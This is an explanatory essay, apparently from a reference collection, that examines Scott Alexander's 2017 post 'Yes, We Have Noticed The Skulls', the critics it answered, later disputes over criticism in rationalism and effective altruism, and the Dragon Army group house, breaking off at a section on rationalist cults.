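# "Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls": Scott Alexander's argument that rationalists know how earlier movements failed

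## What the essay says and what it was answering

*Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* is an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, published on his site, Slate Star Codex, on 7 April 2017. Critics had been accusing the rationalist community, to which he belongs, of repeating an old mistake by trying to remake thought or society through reason while trusting their own reasoning too much. Alexander agreed that earlier people who tried this had often done terribly, but argued that rationalists knew this, had read up on it, and were trying to do the opposite.

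The rationalist community is a loose group of people trying to reason with fewer errors. It formed in the late 2000s around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, where the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement. Slate Star Codex later became a third gathering place. Most of the writing happened outside universities. *rat traps*, published in the magazine Asterisk, describes blogs with no institution behind them, where people published as if they were up for tenure, in very long posts broken up by hand-drawn memes and charts.

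Effective altruism is a neighbouring movement that shares many members with rationalism. Its members use evidence and argument to try to find the ways of doing the most good, and many give away a fixed share of their income. Alexander has written for both audiences. Jason Crawford (2021) counted more than 1,500 posts across Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, when he compiled a beginner's guide to Alexander's work.

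### The dispute

The quarrel started with a fairly friendly remark. In a podcast interview the journalist Ezra Klein was asking the economist Tyler Cowen for quick reactions to various things, and one of them was "the rationality community". Cowen asked what he meant. Klein named LessWrong, Slate Star Codex, Hanson, the writer Julia Galef and sometimes the economist Bryan Caplan, people who put ideas like signalling and cognitive bias up front. (Signalling is behaviour whose real purpose is to show other people something about oneself.)

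In *Excerpt from my chat with Ezra*, the passage he posted on his blog, Cowen answered that he read and enjoyed all of them. But he would approve of them much more if they called themselves the irrationality community, because theirs was "just another kind of religion". He saw nothing wrong with that in itself. He found the notion that this was the true and objective place to stand "highly objectionable", because to him it was "an extremely culturally specific way of viewing the world". He added that some of the people Klein had named were guiltier of this than others.

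An argument followed on blogs and Twitter. Alexander's essay opens with links to Cowen and two other critics, the columnist Noah Smith and the policy writer Will Wilkinson, but it does not take their objections one by one. Alexander told a reader in the comments that he had answered Wilkinson on Twitter. The essay is aimed more at the people in the replies, where he said somebody had posted a picture of Spock, the coldly logical officer from *Star Trek*.

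### The failed movements and the book reviews

Alexander begins with economists and psychiatrists, who he says keep hearing complaints that their professions dealt with long ago. He then writes a speech for an imaginary critic of rationalists, an "annoying person who's never read anything about rationality". The critic says that nobody is perfectly rational, and that getting things right also takes expertise, intuition, trial and error and some humility, so self-taught people shouldn't reject universities. The critic adds that Communist-style attempts to rebuild society on rational lines ended in disaster, that being rational is a sort of religion, and that people ought to leave room for emotions, art and helping others.

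Alexander replies that some of this is simple misunderstanding, and that the rest consists of criticisms rationalists made first, against earlier rationalists or against faults in their own movement. He even calls such complaints "necessarily the opposite of reality", because the critics claim that rationalists never think about exactly what rationalists worry about most. "Necessarily" is too strong, since people can worry about a fault and still have it, but nothing later in the essay depends on the word.

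He also grants that some of the charges were once fair. His examples are Sidney and Beatrice Webb, the British socialists who wrote an admiring book about Stalin's Soviet Union; the architect Le Corbusier; the playwright George Bernard Shaw; Marx and the Soviets; and the Behaviorists, psychologists who explained behavior by stimulus and response. He groups them all under the Progressive movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, though the label fits several of them only loosely. He includes his own community too, saying that the early days of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong "had a lot of this".

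Then he tells the reader to notice how many of the names are blue. These are links, which he says go to his own reviews of books about those people and how they went wrong. Much of his claim to have learned from history depends on these reviews, and their lessons are less simple than "do the opposite".

The post that helps Alexander's case most is *Book Review: Seeing Like A State* (2017), published three weeks before the essay. It discusses the political scientist James Scott's study of "High Modernism", the faith that experts can design a society from scientific first principles. The worst offender was the architect Le Corbusier, who drew up a plan to bulldoze and rebuild Moscow. When the Soviets rejected it, he relabelled it as a plan for Paris and offered it to the French. His followers built Brasília for 500,000 people. Twenty years later it was half full, while almost a million people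 lived in the suburbs that had grown up around it. The planners' error was to override what Scott calls *metis*, the practical knowledge that residents and farmers have of their own surroundings and can't easily write down.

Alexander accepts this but is "not sure what overarching lesson" he took from the book. Tanzanian farmers knew more than the agricultural scientists who came to correct them, but one could tell the same story in favour of people who refuse vaccines. Meiji Japan changed nearly everything at once and flourished. Still, he applies the book to his own movement. He thinks the High Modernists and the LessWrong project share more than a word, so his working rule is to be wary when rationalists branch out into self-help, where people have had centuries to build up *metis*, and more hopeful about neglected subjects such as existential risk (threats to the survival of humanity),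 where there is no traditional wisdom to override. In this case, as the essay describes, a past failure changed his view of what his own side should attempt.

The reviews on communism are older. In *Book Review: Singer on Marx* (2014), about a short introduction by the philosopher Peter Singer, Alexander concludes that Marx refused on principle to plan how a communist society would run. Marx expected history to settle the details, and he thought human nature so malleable that greed would disappear along with capitalism. Alexander's lesson is that cooperation is hard to produce and can't be assumed. There will still be free riders after the capitalists are gone, and a reformer needs a system that deals with them better than the old one did.

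Eleven days later, in *Book Review: Red Plenty* (2014), he reviewed Francis Spufford's half-fictional account of Soviet planning. Here the problem is allocation. A tyre factory has a quota of 150,000 tyres and a machine that can make only 100,000, so its managers wreck the machine in the hope of getting a newer model. The makers have cancelled that model because the state measures their output by weight and the better machine is lighter. Alexander thinks prices would have prevented this. But the book also made him realise that he was "super attracted to Communism", or at least to the dream of clever people solving the equations for everybody's benefit. He wonders what might have happened if the leadership had listened to Leonid Kantorovich, the mathematician who invented linear programming, a method for finding the best use of limited resources. On his reading, Soviet communism is what happens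 when a state kills its experts in government, brings in clever people from unrelated fields and then ignores them too. A planner could conclude from the review that the idea never had a proper trial. That makes it an odd warning about past failures, although his frankness about the attraction is the sort of self-suspicion he credits rationalists with.

The review relevant to the Webbs is Alexander's of *Chronicles of Wasted Time*, the memoir of the journalist Malcolm Muggeridge, who went to Moscow in the 1930s as a believer and left in disgust. David Henderson quoted the review at length on Econlib in August 2015. Muggeridge and his colleagues competed to see what they could make Western visitors believe. He got an honourable mention for persuading Lord Marley that the authorities permitted food queues to make over-zealous workers rest. Alexander concludes that two kinds of error trade off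 against each other. People determined never to overlook a gulag easily fall for stories about secret internment camps in America, and people determined never to fall for such stories may overlook a gulag. People who trust the experts end up buying the Webbs' book. This is probably the wisest point in any of the reviews, but it is hard to reconcile with the slogan of the later essay, because it implies that doing the opposite of what the previous movement did is itself a well-known way of going wrong.

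Behaviorism and Shaw are the weak spots. The closest Alexander comes to reviewing the Behaviorists is *Book Review: Behavior – The Control Of Perception* (2017), about a book by William Powers, a rival theorist who held that the brain works like a stack of thermostats. Alexander writes there that Behaviorism's original appeal "is a mystery to me", which does little to explain how it went wrong. He seems not to have reviewed anything on Shaw before the essay appeared. *Book Review: History Of The Fabian Society* (2018), published a year later, covers the socialist society that Shaw and the Webbs helped to lead, but it treats the Fabians as a success. Alexander describes them as a small group of idealists who thought strategically, acted with discipline and carried democratic socialism from the fringe to the centre of intellectual life. He suggests that people who want to change the world should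 study them as generals study Napoleon.

### The practices, the skulls and the concessions

After pointing to the reviews, Alexander lists what rationalists do differently. They don't think they have achieved rationality, and they keep trying to get people to call them "aspiring rationalists", though the phrase is too long to catch on. They try to doubt themselves before they criticise others. Many keep public lists of their past mistakes, or have accounts on Admonymous, a website for receiving anonymous criticism. As evidence that they don't despise universities or expertise, he cites the latest community survey, in which about 20% of those over 30 had PhDs. That is far more than in the general population, and it refutes the idea that rationalists are a club of autodidacts. It is weaker evidence that they defer to expertise, since someone with a doctorate in physics can be as dismissive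 of sociologists as anyone else.

Alexander also argues that rationalists don't want to sweep away existing institutions, and he cites a catchphrase as evidence. The English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer tells him to find out what it is for, and says he may get permission to remove it once he can explain why it was put there. Among rationalists, Alexander writes, anyone can interrupt a proposal with "Chesterton's fence!" and everybody understands that the burden of proof is back on the person who wants the change. He knows of no other community where this works. The rule directly counters Le Corbusier's approach, and Alexander had opened his review of *Seeing Like A State* by calling it the book Chesterton would have written if he had gone into economic history.

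Alexander answers the remaining criticisms more briefly. He writes that rationalists have disowned Spock "approximately one zillion times", that they include painters, poets, dancers and novelists, and that nobody who has met them would accuse them of having no romantic lives. He also says they are not a religion "any more than everything else is", which barely disagrees with Cowen. Cowen had said that the community was one more religion among many and should not mistake its own outlook for the objective one. Alexander accepts something close to the first claim and does not address the second.

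Alexander mentions effective altruism in one sentence at the end of the list. He writes that rationalists are among its strongest supporters, that they encourage one another to give to charity, and that some of them founded or lead charitable organisations. He is answering the complaint that rationalists only want to be right. He gives a history of failed rational reform but not of failed philanthropy.

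Alexander then writes that he is the last person to deny that the road is "littered with the skulls of the people who tried to do this". But he says rationalists have noticed them, and that they saw the "creepy skull pyramids" and resolved to "do the opposite of what those guys did". The image takes up three sentences and tells no story, though people who retell it sometimes make it into a fable in which adventurers come across the bones, remark on them and march on to the same end. He follows it with comparisons. The best doctors are humbled by the history of blood-letting, the best leftists by Soviet authoritarianism, and the best generals by Vietnam and Iraq. He makes this claim only about "the best" in each group, which leaves open how the ordinary ones behave.

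He closes the paragraph by asking critics to do a quick search before accusing rationalists of one of these faults, to see whether everybody in the movement has been condemning it "since the beginning". That phrase doesn't fit well with what he admitted a few paragraphs earlier about the early days of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

The essay ends with large concessions. Alexander says rationalists are "almost certainly still making horrendous mistakes", for which people thirty years from now will rightly criticise them. But he says these will be new mistakes, "original and exciting" ones, rather than those everyone thinks of on hearing the word "rational". At worst, they will be the kind described by Hofstadter's law, a joke by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Alexander is thus granting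 that some errors persist even when people know about them, but he doesn't say which earlier movements might have failed because of such errors. He also doesn't allow for the more ordinary case in which a group knows about an old mistake, could avoid it, and makes it anyway.

Alexander ultimately hopes only that a community devoted to checking its own thinking will make "slightly fewer" horrendous mistakes than people who don't bother, and will have "at least a tiny bit of a leg up" in working out what is true. His argument has two steps, and either could fail while the other held. The first would apply even to a group that knew no history, and the second even to a group that nobody had ever criticised.

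1. If a criticism of a group is so familiar that anyone could recite it, the group has probably heard it already and acted on it.
2. A group that has studied how earlier attempts failed, and is trying not to fail in the same ways, is less likely to repeat those failures.

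## Whether a familiar criticism can be dismissed as already known

Alexander begins his case for the first step with economists. On Slate Star Codex, he imagines an improv show in which he has to play someone who criticises economists without having read any economics. His character complains that they sit in armchairs building models in which everyone is greedy or perfectly rational, that they didn't predict the housing bubble or the fall of Lehman Brothers, and that they act shocked when the world ignores their theories. Alexander thinks this speech is such a cliché that it ought to make people suspicious. He argues that it would be very strange if practically everyone except economists knew what was wrong with economics.

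He also explains where the cliché came from. Some of the complaints are misunderstandings of what economists are trying to do. The rest, as he tells it, began as younger economists' criticisms of older ones. The younger economists mostly won and moved on to behavioural and experimental economics, but the public had picked up their arguments and kept repeating them. He allows that the new approach probably has a lot of problems too, but doubts that a random person on the street knows what they are.

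His second comparison is with his own field. People tell him that psychiatrists blame everything on the patient's mother, which he considers about forty years out of date, or on a lack of serotonin, which he calls a distortion of ideas that are fifteen years out of date. The worst charge is that psychiatrists shock people into submission. This refers to electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass an electric current through a patient's brain, usually to treat severe depression. Alexander says the modern treatment is safe, painless and extremely effective, and that doctors rarely use it because of its old reputation. He calls such a criticism "the exact opposite of reality". If he is right, the real problem is underuse, and complaints about overuse helped to cause it.

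This goes further than his point about economists, because he says psychiatrists have overcorrected their fault, not just corrected it. He makes the stronger claim again when he turns to the imaginary critic of rationalists, but the comparison doesn't hold. Anyone can count how often doctors give electroconvulsive therapy. The equivalent for rationalists would be a community so afraid of arrogance that it had become too deferential to professors and too slow to trust its own arguments. Alexander doesn't say this has happened, only that rationalists worry a great deal about arrogance. That refutes a critic who thinks they have never considered the subject, but not one who thinks they are arrogant.

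Not all psychiatrists share Alexander's impatience with their critics. In the Psychiatric Times article *It's Time for Us to Stop Being So Defensive About Criticisms*, a psychiatrist who is proud of the profession argues that critiques of it are necessary and that psychiatry dismisses them "at its own peril".

### What a cliché is worth as evidence

A familiar criticism is no evidence of a flaw if outsiders make it equally often of groups with and without the flaw. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 groups have a certain flaw, so we start by giving any one group a 30% chance of having it. If outsiders accuse 90% of groups, whether or not they have the flaw, they will accuse 27 of the 30 flawed groups and 63 of the 70 sound ones. Of those 90 accused groups, 27 have the flaw, which is still 30%, so the accusation gives us no reason to change our estimate.

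Suppose instead that outsiders accuse 90% of the flawed groups and 30% of the sound ones. They accuse 27 flawed groups and 21 sound ones, so the chance that an accused group is flawed rises to 27 in 48, or about 56%.

An accusation is evidence of a flaw only to the extent that the flaw makes the accusation more likely. People do repeat clichés without checking, so a cliché will often be closer to the first case than the second, and Alexander is right to give it little weight. But in the first case the figure stays at 30% rather than falling, so someone who hears a tired complaint about rationalists and concludes that it must be false has made a mistake too.

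For the complaint to count in the group's favour, outsiders would have to accuse sound groups more often than flawed ones. If they accused 90% of sound groups and 60% of flawed ones, the chance that the group is flawed would drop from 30% to about 22%. That could happen, but it isn't really what Alexander describes in psychiatry, where past criticism changed what doctors did. The flaw became rarer, so the starting figure should be much lower than 30%. We would learn this from how doctors now behave, not from how old the complaint is.

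### The straw man charge

In the first comment under the essay, Ashley Yakeley accused Alexander of setting up "a straw anti-rationalist", a weak version of his critics' view that was easy to refute. Alexander answered that "this is the kind of criticism we actually get". Yakeley pointed out that it wasn't the criticism Wilkinson had made. On Yakeley's reading, Wilkinson thought that getting the right answer to everything was usually the wrong goal, not that rationalists were looking for right answers in the wrong way.

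Another commenter, AnonYEmous, proposed the term "tin man" for a weak argument that people actually make. The term seems to fit the imaginary critic's argument. Answering a bad argument is fine if many people believe it. But Alexander links to three thoughtful critics and then writes a speech for a foolish one, and a reader who doesn't follow the links could easily mistake the speech for a summary of what the three said.

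A commenter called nelshoy defended Alexander by distinguishing "stuff rationalists do" from things most of them have discussed and are aware of. Nelshoy argued that criticism is supposed to tell people something they don't know, that a huge share of the criticism rationalists receive is already common knowledge among them, and that critics could at least give examples. That request is reasonable, but the distinction weakens Alexander's argument. If people can discuss a fault and still have it, a long record of discussion doesn't show that they have got rid of it.

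Commenters drew a more useful criticism out of the complaint that rationalism is a religion, which sounds like the emptiest cliché of all. murbard said that rationalists had no right to complain of the comparison, because they had been known to wear robes and chant ritual songs in deliberate imitation of religion. sketerpot replied that an occasional amusing ritual doesn't make anyone worse at reasoning. Then ignition suggested that the critics might mean that rationalists have a strong and cohesive subculture, so their odd conclusions probably come from its customs and not from universal reason. This is close to Cowen's view, and people could investigate it, for instance by checking whether careful reasoners outside the subculture reach the same conclusions.

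### Wilkinson, Caplan and Galef

Wilkinson had set out his objections, most of them about motive, in a thread of fourteen tweets. Avoiding the common errors of thought brings surprisingly few personal benefits, he wrote, so something else has to make a person care about being wrong. He agreed with David Hume that reason serves desires that are not themselves rational, and he saw almost no interest among rationalists in cultivating those desires. He thought Bayes' law, the rule for revising probabilities that produced the figures above, mattered much less than what makes people care about applying it. He also suggested that if ordinary muddled thinking helps people keep their friends and their sense of who they are, preferring accuracy may be a sign of being bad at life.

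Wilkinson's criticism does not resemble the speech about Spock. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was angry when he first read it, then decided that Wilkinson's questions were good and that telling him to read the community's old essays would not answer them. So he gave his own reasons for pursuing rationality. He found it fun and valued truth for its own sake. He had met his wife and most of his best friends through the community. He was afraid of losing money on bad trades, and he thought that everyone might die if the people who build artificial general intelligence reason sloppily. He agreed with the most provocative point, writing that somebody whose life is going well enough should learn a few tricks and get on with it.

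Mowshowitz did use Alexander's argument once, against Wilkinson's claim that rationalists take no interest in shaping their motives. He replied that they devote a huge share of their effort to this, pointed to their work on habits, weakness of will and self-deception, and suggested that Wilkinson had overlooked it. The argument works here because Wilkinson's claim was about what rationalists are interested in, so examples of their interest count against it. Such examples would not have answered his other questions.

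Bryan Caplan had responded to Cowen on Econlib three days before Alexander's essay. He called the rationality community "one of the brightest lights in the modern intellectual firmament" and said that its fundamentals, Bayesian reasoning and awareness of bias, "provide the one true, objective vantage point". Cowen had objected to exactly this attitude, so his complaint was true of at least one of the community's admirers. Even Mowshowitz thought Caplan had gone too far.

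Caplan then named two blind spots. He thought rationalists were dogmatic about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being, and dismissed "devastating" counter-examples to it. He also thought they too readily believed in science-fiction scenarios such as brain emulation and hostile AI, which he said deserved microscopic starting probabilities. He blamed both on the appeal of neat constructions to logical minds. Robin Hanson objected to the second charge on Twitter, saying that calling a scenario weird only repeats that one finds it unlikely.

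Alexander replied to the first charge in the comments, in what looks like a draft of the essay. He wrote that the objections to utilitarianism "have been raised and discussed", as have objections to every philosophical theory, and that a survey showed about as many academic philosophers favoured consequentialism (the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs) as any rival view. Another commenter, DM, agreed about the survey but drew a different lesson, that every well-developed rival also seems to face devastating counter-examples. Philosophers can know an objection and still have no good answer to it. A third commenter, Kieran McCarthy, settled more than pointing to past discussion could have. He checked Alexander's own reader survey and found that slightly under 47% were consequentialists, so Caplan was wrong to say "most".

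Alexander Kruel's comment is the most useful one on the page for this question. He thought Caplan was wrong to say that rationalists dismiss the problems with their ethics. Kruel wrote that they know the framework is broken, and his complaint was that they still draw practical conclusions from it. Telling him that rationalists have already heard the objection would only confirm his point that they know about the problems.

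Julia Galef's reply to Cowen was more modest than Caplan's. She argued that everyone is overconfident and assumes their own outlook is correct, but that rationalists at least sometimes try to compensate by asking for criticism and admitting uncertainty, which other people almost never do. She also thought rationalists were unusually open about the premises of their moral views. This is a better defence than Alexander's because it compares rationalists with other people instead of relying on the age of the complaint, though she offered impressions and no measurements. Mowshowitz agreed with much of it but didn't want to be judged relative to other people. Cowen's remark about cultural narrowness prompted his own complaint that too many rationalists had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and were absorbing the same ideas from one another. So even a vague criticism can be useful to someone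 willing to work out what it might mean in practice.

### Criticism that everyone applauds

Effective altruists also used the argument. David Manheim did so in a dispute over longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and Alexander returned to the subject in 2022. That year, some effective altruists offered at least $100,000 in prizes for the best criticisms of their movement. Mowshowitz (2022) entered the contest with *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, arguing that the movement welcomes criticism of its tactics, and to some extent of its strategy, but treats challenges to its basic framework as mistakes. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought the organisers took for granted, starting with utilitarianism. He also disliked their request for "constructive" entries, which reminded him of bosses who refuse to hear about a problem until someone has a solution.

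Alexander thought almost the reverse. In *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* he described a 2019 meeting of the American Psychiatric Association whose programme was full of sessions on racism and bias in psychiatry. He wrote that psychiatrists will enthusiastically agree if you tell them that their field is systemically racist and that the true problem is capitalism. But they may take offence if you ask why they prescribe s-ketamine for depression that other drugs haven't helped, when they could use racemic ketamine, the ordinary mixture from which s-ketamine comes. They may also take offence if you ask whether it is ethical to charge poor patients a three-digit fee for a missed appointment.

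His explanation is that the sweeping criticism accuses no one in particular and demands little beyond more awareness, while the question about ketamine implies that the psychiatrist being asked is failing patients and should learn about an unfamiliar drug. Levine (2025), in *Criticisms That Establishment Psychiatry Can and Cannot Tolerate*, argues instead that psychiatry tolerates any criticism that would apply equally to the rest of medicine, and attacks or ignores criticisms that threaten its standing as a branch of medicine. Both accounts fit the sessions on racism, but Levine's fits the ketamine question less well, since people accuse doctors of every kind of following the drug companies. Both writers rely only on their own observations.

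Alexander's example from effective altruism is a review of Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders. The reviewer argued that its spending on criminal justice reform had done much less good than its other programmes, and that Open Philanthropy had kept spending for some time after this was easy to see. The replies were polite, but Alexander had the impression that the review "hit a nerve". He contrasts it with a post that told effective altruists to think less individualistically. He could have guessed that post's conclusion before reading it, but not the review's. Someone was going to write the post whatever the movement was like, while the review depended on what the reviewer found.

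Alexander applies the same thought to complaints like Mowshowitz's, that the movement accepts only the criticism that flatters it. He says that any article on the subject has to make this point next, and that people would include it "whether it was true or not". He therefore advises being especially careful in judging whether it is true this time. This is a better account of what a cliché shows than the one he gave in 2017, although he still ends by calling the complaint "the exact opposite of the truth".

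The rest of the post is hard to reconcile with the earlier essay. In 2017 Alexander took psychiatrists' long familiarity with a criticism as a reason to think they had acted on it, perhaps too much. The psychiatrists in his 2022 post know the criticism by heart, hold seminars about it, and carry on as before. Mowshowitz commented, in Alexander's follow-up on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), that they were "totally faking it". Some of Alexander's earlier evidence for rationalist self-correction also looks like the kind of criticism that gets applauded. People who call themselves "aspiring rationalists" lose nothing by admitting to a weakness that everybody shares. Public lists of mistakes are better evidence, since their writers have to name particular errors. Alexander can consistently hold, as he does in both pieces, that sweeping complaints from outsiders are uninformative. But if his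 later post is right, a group's familiarity with a complaint doesn't show that it has dealt with the problem.

### Which criticisms effective altruists take in

In early 2023 about ten effective altruists anonymously published "Doing EA Better", a critique of more than 20,000 words. An extract from it, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, distinguishes "shallow" from "deep" criticism. A shallow critic uses the movement's own vocabulary and might suggest rating some programme 12% higher. A deep critic says that something fundamental is wrong, criticises prominent people, or writes like an outsider. The group thought effective altruists welcome shallow criticism but resist deep criticism, and that critics keep quiet because so much of the money comes from a few closely connected funders.

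Their main example is *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, a pseudonymous entry to the 2022 contest. It appeared in August 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The entry warned that the movement depended on money from the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had a motive to protect his reputation, and would suffer if he became involved in a scandal. It also criticised the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for praising him without treating his donations as a conflict of interest. The entry won no prize, though one panelist highlighted it as pointing to an important risk.

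This example supports Alexander's view nearly as well as the anonymous group's. The entry was deep in the group's sense, but it was also specific in Alexander's, because it named a donor, an organisation and a practice that the movement could have changed. Their real disagreement is over broad attacks on the movement's foundations. Alexander expects people to nod along to these, while the group expects them to shut the critic out. The evidence is mixed. The group reports that two researchers, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, lost friends and collaborators after writing a paper critical of the movement's approach to existential risk. But a commenter on *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, who writes a critical blog called Ineffective Altruism, is continually surprised by how receptive effective altruists are. They invite the blogger to speak and often read the densest posts to the end,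 although the blogger has also met pushback and at times been frightened.

Two of the group's proposed reforms bear directly on Alexander's argument. The group wanted effective altruists to stop using their love of criticism as a shield against it, and to stop putting off changes by professing to take a critique very seriously. One of the contest's judges, who read 170 of the entries, gave some support to both sides. He found that most critics made the same few points, some of which dated from 2011. He suggested that the movement might not respond, that critics might not read, or that there might be only so many obvious things to say. But he believed that one perennial criticism had always been true, namely that effective altruists underestimate how uncertain their choice of causes is. He wrote that they had known this for years but mostly didn't act as if they did.

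## Whether knowing about past failures helps a group avoid them

Studying how earlier movements went wrong will protect rationalists only if they picked movements like their own and worked out correctly why those movements failed. They then have to behave differently, and keep doing so when it requires sacrifice or when someone they admire proposes an exception. Alexander's book reviews are evidence about what rationalists have read. The habits he describes, such as calling out "Chesterton's fence!", are some evidence about how they behave in ordinary discussion. He gives no evidence about whether they keep those habits when money, status or a friendship is at stake.

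### Choosing the precedents

Most of the people on Alexander's list wanted to plan a city or a whole society, or admired a government that did. The rationalists of 2017 had blogs, a few non-profits and some shared houses, so Soviet planning may not have been the failure they were most likely to repeat.

In a later discussion on LessWrong, one commenter asked what the community's reference class was, meaning the similar past cases that could be used to estimate how it will turn out. He guessed that it was movements in which a strong personality attracts fans, publishes books, coins an idiom or two and dies, and the fans keep talking about how good the books were. A writer who had come to the community from an earlier rationality movement answered that the last comparable group was General Semantics, the following of Alfred Korzybski. Korzybski taught people not to confuse their descriptions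 of the world with the world itself, and rationalists took the distinction between map and territory from him. If General Semantics is the right precedent, the main danger is irrelevance, and reading about Stalin doesn't help a group avoid that.

Small, inward-looking groups are another candidate. Alexander's list includes no cults, but the commenter bbeck310 brought up the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who also claimed to live by reason and seemed to outsiders like a personality cult.

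Another commenter on Slate Star Codex, Jaskologist, thought rationalists had missed an obvious skull. Many of them practise polyamory, which Jaskologist pointed out is an old idea with its own history. If they hadn't noticed that, Jaskologist argued, there was little reason to believe they had noticed other past failures. Cerebral Paul Z. replied that the alternative the critics preferred had failed in the same ways. That reply is fair, because a failure counts against a practice only if it is more common with the practice than without it. But it doesn't answer the wider objection that the group draws up its own list of warnings and has a motive to leave off the ones about things it enjoys.

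### Noticing a fault and stopping there

Ben Kuhn, who ran an effective altruist student group at Harvard, raised a different problem in 2013. In *A critique of effective altruism* he distinguished actually trying to improve the world from pretending to try. Someone who pretends takes the first worthy idea that comes to mind. Kuhn had once planned to do good by writing software to check mathematical proofs, which combined his two best skills, programming and mathematics. Someone who actually tries compares the options and picks the best, even if it is unpleasant.

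Kuhn thought effective altruists had noticed this difference, but "they seem to have stopped there", as though knowing about it made them able to act on it. He called the result "pretending to actually try". One of his examples was that many gave to the global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. He said GiveWell had picked that field because there was enough data to say something useful, and that nobody had shown it was the best.

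He also complained that almost nobody in the movement had researched its precedents, and he named communism as the closest. Aaron Tucker, whom he quotes, pointed out that Marx had recognized the mistakes of an earlier generation of reformers. Marx attacked them for giving workers things the middle class valued, such as schooling and votes, without changing the workers' material conditions. His followers then ran whole countries with plenty of capable technocrats, and it "totally didn't work". This is awkward for Alexander, because Marx's awareness of earlier failures didn't keep his own movement from failing.

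Kuhn's remedy was more self-awareness. He expected that a sufficiently introspective movement could probably notice and solve its other problems. This is hard to reconcile with his opening complaint, that people had noticed a problem and not solved it.

### Dragon Army

A few weeks after Alexander's essay, Duncan Sabien proposed starting a group house in Berkeley. The plan tests Alexander's argument unusually well because Sabien and his critics wrote down their fears beforehand. Sabien worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning. He called the house Dragon Army, after the squad of child soldiers in the novel *Ender's Game*. Members would spend about 90 hours a month on exercise, shared meals, study and projects. Sabien would be "commander", with sole authority over roughly 15 of those hours.

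People kept asking him, in effect, whether he had noticed the skulls. He wrote in the charter that it would be unfair to expect them to stop until he had shown that he had, so he attached a paragraph headed "Caveat/skull" to each of his main proposals. One proposal was to make experiments "unquittable", because people give up the piano long before they are good enough to enjoy it. The caveat was that people misjudge themselves, get locked into something worse than they expected, and wish they had built in a way out. He promised to build one. Another caveat predicted that even people who had agreed to strict standards would resent them once they had to meet them.

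Sabien also relied on an argument much like Alexander's second step. He wrote that there had never been a safer context for such an experiment, because everyone involved was a rationalist. They had read Yudkowsky's founding essays, the Sequences, or soon would, and they knew several techniques for honest conversation. He thought no group was better equipped to stop the experiment from going wrong.

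Zvi Mowshowitz wanted the experiment to go ahead, but he thought this claim oversold what rationalists could do. Sabien's exchanges with critics also made him worry that Sabien cared more about showing he had considered every concern than about the concerns themselves. He allowed that someone who did this rigorously enough might end up safe anyway.

Sabien and Mowshowitz also disagreed about what history taught. Sabien pictured social progress as a pendulum. He thought people had swung too far from strict, authoritarian communities and should move part of the way back. Mowshowitz answered that if you move from 0 to 1 and things get worse, you have little reason to try 0.5, and perhaps more reason to try −1. You may even have been moving along the wrong line altogether. That possibility also counts against Alexander's "do the opposite", since the opposite of a mistake lies on the same line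 as the mistake. Yet Mowshowitz readily set aside a precedent himself. He had heard that an association of intentional communities had banned authoritarian houses because they rarely worked out, but this didn't worry him much, since those communities were trying to last and Dragon Army was trying to achieve something.

Alexander opposed the plan. After some hesitation he called it "a very bad idea", and said it was fine to forcefully urge Sabien to modify it or other people not to join, even if the necessary changes ended the project. The charter identified many past failures, but this did not reassure him, at least for a time. He later partly retreated from his opposition.

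The house ran for six months in 2017 and 2018 with about ten people. In *Dragon Army Retrospective* (2018), Sabien, its founder, gave it a B- compared with an ordinary rationalist house and a D- against its charter's vision, and he gave himself a D. He wrote that the house "never came remotely close" to the disasters some critics had predicted, which included abuse. This is his own account, though he invited readers to ask the other residents. Those who commented publicly described group activities that gave them little and optional events that drew about two people.

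It is unclear how much credit knowing about past failures deserves for this. A commenter pointed out that a dry day doesn't refute a forecaster who gave a 20% chance of rain. Mowshowitz had put the chance of disaster at 25%, of success at 20%, of a failure that taught people something at 30%, and of the house petering out at 25%. One of Sabien's earlier critics now trusted him more, but stood by the original complaint: "You said you'd seen the skulls, but you weren't providing evidence."

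The lack of a good exit plan is the clearest case of a fault that Sabien knew about and didn't fix. He had put the ejector seat in the charter. A commenter who had grown up in a semi-authoritarian culture then warned him that people who let a group run their lives can flounder when they leave, and urged him to plan for it. Sabien replied that exit plans were now first on his list of things to finalise. A year later, "build in a better off-ramp" was among the main pieces of advice he wished he could send to his past self. He explained that he had been reluctant, much as a startup founder might choose to have no exit plan, and that he hadn't wanted people to feel insecure about their housing. He thought he should have arranged for another local house to take in people who wanted to leave after three or four months. More knowledge of past failures would hardly have helped, since he already knew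 about the problem and had promised to address it.

Sabien's larger fault was giving too few orders, the opposite of what most critics had feared. He wrote that he held back partly to avoid upsetting the half of the house that disliked them. When a resident asked whether the house had standards, he answered, "No, and it's my fault." For about six weeks everyone had got up together three times a week to exercise, missing sessions only for illness or travel. Then they declared victory and moved on to other experiments, which he came to regret. Perhaps the accusations of tyranny had made him hesitant, though he doesn't say so. A resident who reread the old comments gave the prize for best prediction to someone who, by another reader's summary, had expected the house to fade because its commander would lack the authority he needed.

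### The Zizians and other high-demand groups

Dragon Army did no great harm, but other groups in and around the community did. For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people associated with such groups. Brennan is a rationalist and knows some of the interviewees well, which made the interviews unusually frank but Brennan less detached. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. The most notorious is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists whom Brennan describes as linked to six violent deaths. Two others are Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival.

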